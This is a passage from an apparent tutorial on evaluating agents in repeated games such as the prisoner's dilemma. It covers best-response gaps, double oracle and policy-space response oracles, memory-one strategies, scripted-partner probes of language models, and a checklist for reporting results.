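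An evaluator has to measure the gap, the most a player could gain by switching strategies, by searching all strategies and not just those on the list. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat in a match they know will last ten rounds. If the list contains only always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, the gap is zero because neither player can gain by switching to another strategy on the list. The true gap is 2 points, which a player could gain by playing tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defecting in the last.

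An algorithm called *double oracle* turns this search into a way of extending the list:

1. Calculate the payoffs between all strategies on the list.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game restricted to the list.
3. For each player, find the best response to that equilibrium among all strategies.
4. If a response earns more than the equilibrium does, add it to the list and start again. Otherwise stop.

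*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalised this to *policy-space response oracles*, for games with too many strategies to search exactly. Each strategy is a neural network, and step 3 trains a new network by trial and error against the fixed mix of existing ones. The payoffs come from simulated matches. Step 2 can also use mixes that aren't equilibria.

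Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but it may have to add every strategy first. For example, the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors uses all three moves. The payoff table also grows quickly, and with three players and 20 policies each, it has 8,000 entries.

The prisoner's dilemma with ten known rounds shows how much the result can depend on step 2. Suppose the initial list contains always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, and the algorithm always picks the most cooperative equilibrium. It begins with mutual tit-for-tat, adds strategies that defect earlier and earlier, and ends at mutual defection after nine additions. But if it picks mutual defection at the start, it finds no better response and stops immediately. Both runs end at a true equilibrium, but only the first shows that cooperation was vulnerable.

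Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses can become too specialised against one equilibrium. They reduce this risk by giving every existing policy at least a small probability of being used in training.

The same search can test an opponent panel. The evaluator keeps the agent fixed and trains an opponent to score as many points as possible against it. Against tit-for-two-tats, such an opponent could learn to defect every other round, as Tester does. If the trained opponent exploits the agent in a way that no opponent on the panel does, the panel is missing an important kind of opponent.

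Training may miss a better response that exists, so the measured gap is a lower bound, apart from sampling error in the payoffs. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, examined the common shortcut of pooling the strategies from several searches and measuring gaps only against those. When they compared it with exact best responses in simplified poker, they found that the shortcut made one method look better than its rivals even though its true gap was larger than theirs.

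Wang and colleagues also suggest judging a list by the smallest full-game gap that any mix of its strategies can achieve, because the list's own equilibrium can be a poor guide. They drew five lists of five strategies each from a simplified poker game. The equilibria of these lists had gaps of 0.39 to 0.78, while the best mixes they found had gaps of 0.19 to 0.40. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this measure can't distinguish between lists that contain always defect. They all get a perfect score of zero, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the full game.

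A small gap suggests that players have little reason to leave an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they would reach it. If matches average ten rounds and have no known end, mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection both have a gap of zero. To predict which one the agents will reach, an evaluator also needs to know where they start and how they learn.

A small gap also doesn't mean that behaviour is close to an exact equilibrium. When both players know that a match lasts 200 rounds, mutual tit-for-tat has a gap of 2 points out of 600, but in every exact equilibrium both players defect in every round.

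Players can end up worse off even as the gap to equilibrium shrinks. Marris and colleagues started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter. In a game that wasn't zero-sum, the population moved closer to equilibrium when policies were rated by deviation ratings, but not when they were rated by average payoff. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods.

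### Checking every strategy of one kind

In simple games, an evaluator can include every strategy of a certain complexity instead of choosing among them. García and Traulsen's enumeration, for example, has eight rules. *Memory-one strategies* respond to both players' moves in the last round, and there are 32 deterministic ones, counting the opening move. With three rounds of memory, there are about 18 billion billion sets of replies, so enumeration soon becomes impossible.

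Memory-one strategies are especially useful for calculating the best-response gap. If the opponent's rule depends only on the last round, earlier rounds can't affect its next move. A player therefore gains nothing by remembering those rounds, provided the chance of another round is always the same. One of the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies is then a best response among all possible strategies, including those with unlimited memory.

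One version of generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, the limit that Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives for very long matches. At a continuation probability of 0.9, two of these players earn 30 points each. By checking the 32 candidates, an evaluator can be sure, without training any agents, that a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns about 31.05 against this strategy, so the gap is 1.05. To remove the gap, the generous player must forgive no more than about 26 per cent of defections.

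*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) provides similar guarantees for some players with longer memories. It studies strategies that respond to the other player's last n moves, and identifies those that never defect first and make full cooperation the other player's best reply. Full cooperation remains the best reply even if the other player remembers more than n rounds.

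An evaluator may need more than memory-one strategies, because these results don't apply when players know which round is the last. In that case, the best response depends on the round number.

They also concern one opponent at a time. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) found that strategies with longer memories can do better when the same strategy has to face several opponents. A likely reason is that earlier rounds help a player work out which opponent it is facing.

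Populations are another exception. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* ran Moran processes for all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies. With more than three players, no memory-one strategy ranked among the top five. Sun and colleagues found that longer memory helped cooperation evolve in endlessly repeated games without errors. The advantage depended on long matches, because short ones don't provide enough history to use.

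An evaluator can use memory-one strategies to check whether any player could gain by deviating from a memory-one equilibrium. To predict how much a population of language models would cooperate, the evaluator would need evidence about the strategies those models use.

### Changing a partner's behaviour on purpose

An evaluator can also check whether the matches put the agent in all the situations that matter. After each round except the last, the agent is in one of four situations, depending on what it and its opponent just did. The table shows how many times each situation occurs for the tit-for-tat agent on the original four-opponent panel.

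| What happened in the last round | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 27 |
| Agent cooperated, opponent defected | 1 |
| Agent defected, opponent cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 8 |

This panel can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger because it never creates the situation in which they act differently. Adding suspicious tit-for-tat would create that situation four times in a single match.

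The evaluator can script a partner's moves and vary them systematically. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes such tests for 20 simulated business relationships in which each agent decides how much of its resources to contribute. One test raises every agent's contribution from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points. At four of the levels, it also halves one agent's contribution and checks whether that agent gains while its partners lose.

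Other tests have everyone contribute half by default, but make one agent contribute nothing throughout the episode, only early on, only in the last step, or from some point in the second half. In another version, the agent gradually reduces its contribution over the last fifth of the episode. Switching abruptly to defection partway through was never exploitative in 504 tests. The gradual reduction was exploitative in six of the 20 environments, but raised returns by at most 0.41 per cent.

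Pant and Yu present this audit as a way to study trained policies, but the contribution test fixes every agent's actions in advance. The test gave the same results for every learning algorithm they tried. The timing tests also follow set schedules. These results show when each environment rewards defection, which is useful to know before testing an agent there, but not whether any trained agent would defect.

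To test the agent itself, the evaluator should script only the partner and let the agent choose its own moves. For example, two matches can be identical until round 5, when the partner defects in one and cooperates in the other. If the partner cooperates in every later round of both, the difference in the agent's later moves shows how it responds to a single defection. Language models may answer the same prompt differently each time, so testing them requires many such pairs.

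The evaluator can also replace one of the agent's own moves with a defection while the partner keeps cooperating, which would distinguish tit-for-tat from win-stay, lose-shift. A language model may react differently to a defection it didn't choose, so the evaluator should also look for cases where the model defected on its own.

These probes show only how the agent responds to the changes the evaluator tries. A scripted partner doesn't react to the agent, so the probes can't show whether two agents would re-establish cooperation. Testing that requires matches between real agents, including copies of the agent under test.

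### What to report

The next table shows what readers need to judge a list of strategies. The example is again the tit-for-tat agent on the original panel, assuming the players know the match will last ten rounds.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| How the evaluation uses the list, and each strategy's full rule | Opponent panel; generous tit-for-tat forgives 10% of defections |
| Payoffs, match length, noise and what the agent knows about the ending | 5, 3, 1 and 0; ten rounds; no noise; length known |
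| Cooperation rate with each opponent | Always defect 10%, the others 100% |
| Range when one strategy is missing | 70 to 100% |
| Strategies added as a check, including any that made no difference | Suspicious tit-for-tat: 72%; one defection in round 3: 80% |
| Situations that never arose | Agent defected, opponent cooperated |
| Best-response gap for any claimed equilibrium, and how the evaluator searched for it | Mutual tit-for-tat: 2 points per player per match, calculated exactly |
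| Partners that the list is meant to represent | None in particular |

For agents that don't follow a fixed rule, the report also needs to give the number of matches against each opponent, so that readers can judge how much of the results is due to chance.

The separate cooperation rates are the most useful item because readers can weight them by the partners they expect, which they can't do with the overall figure of 77.5 per cent.
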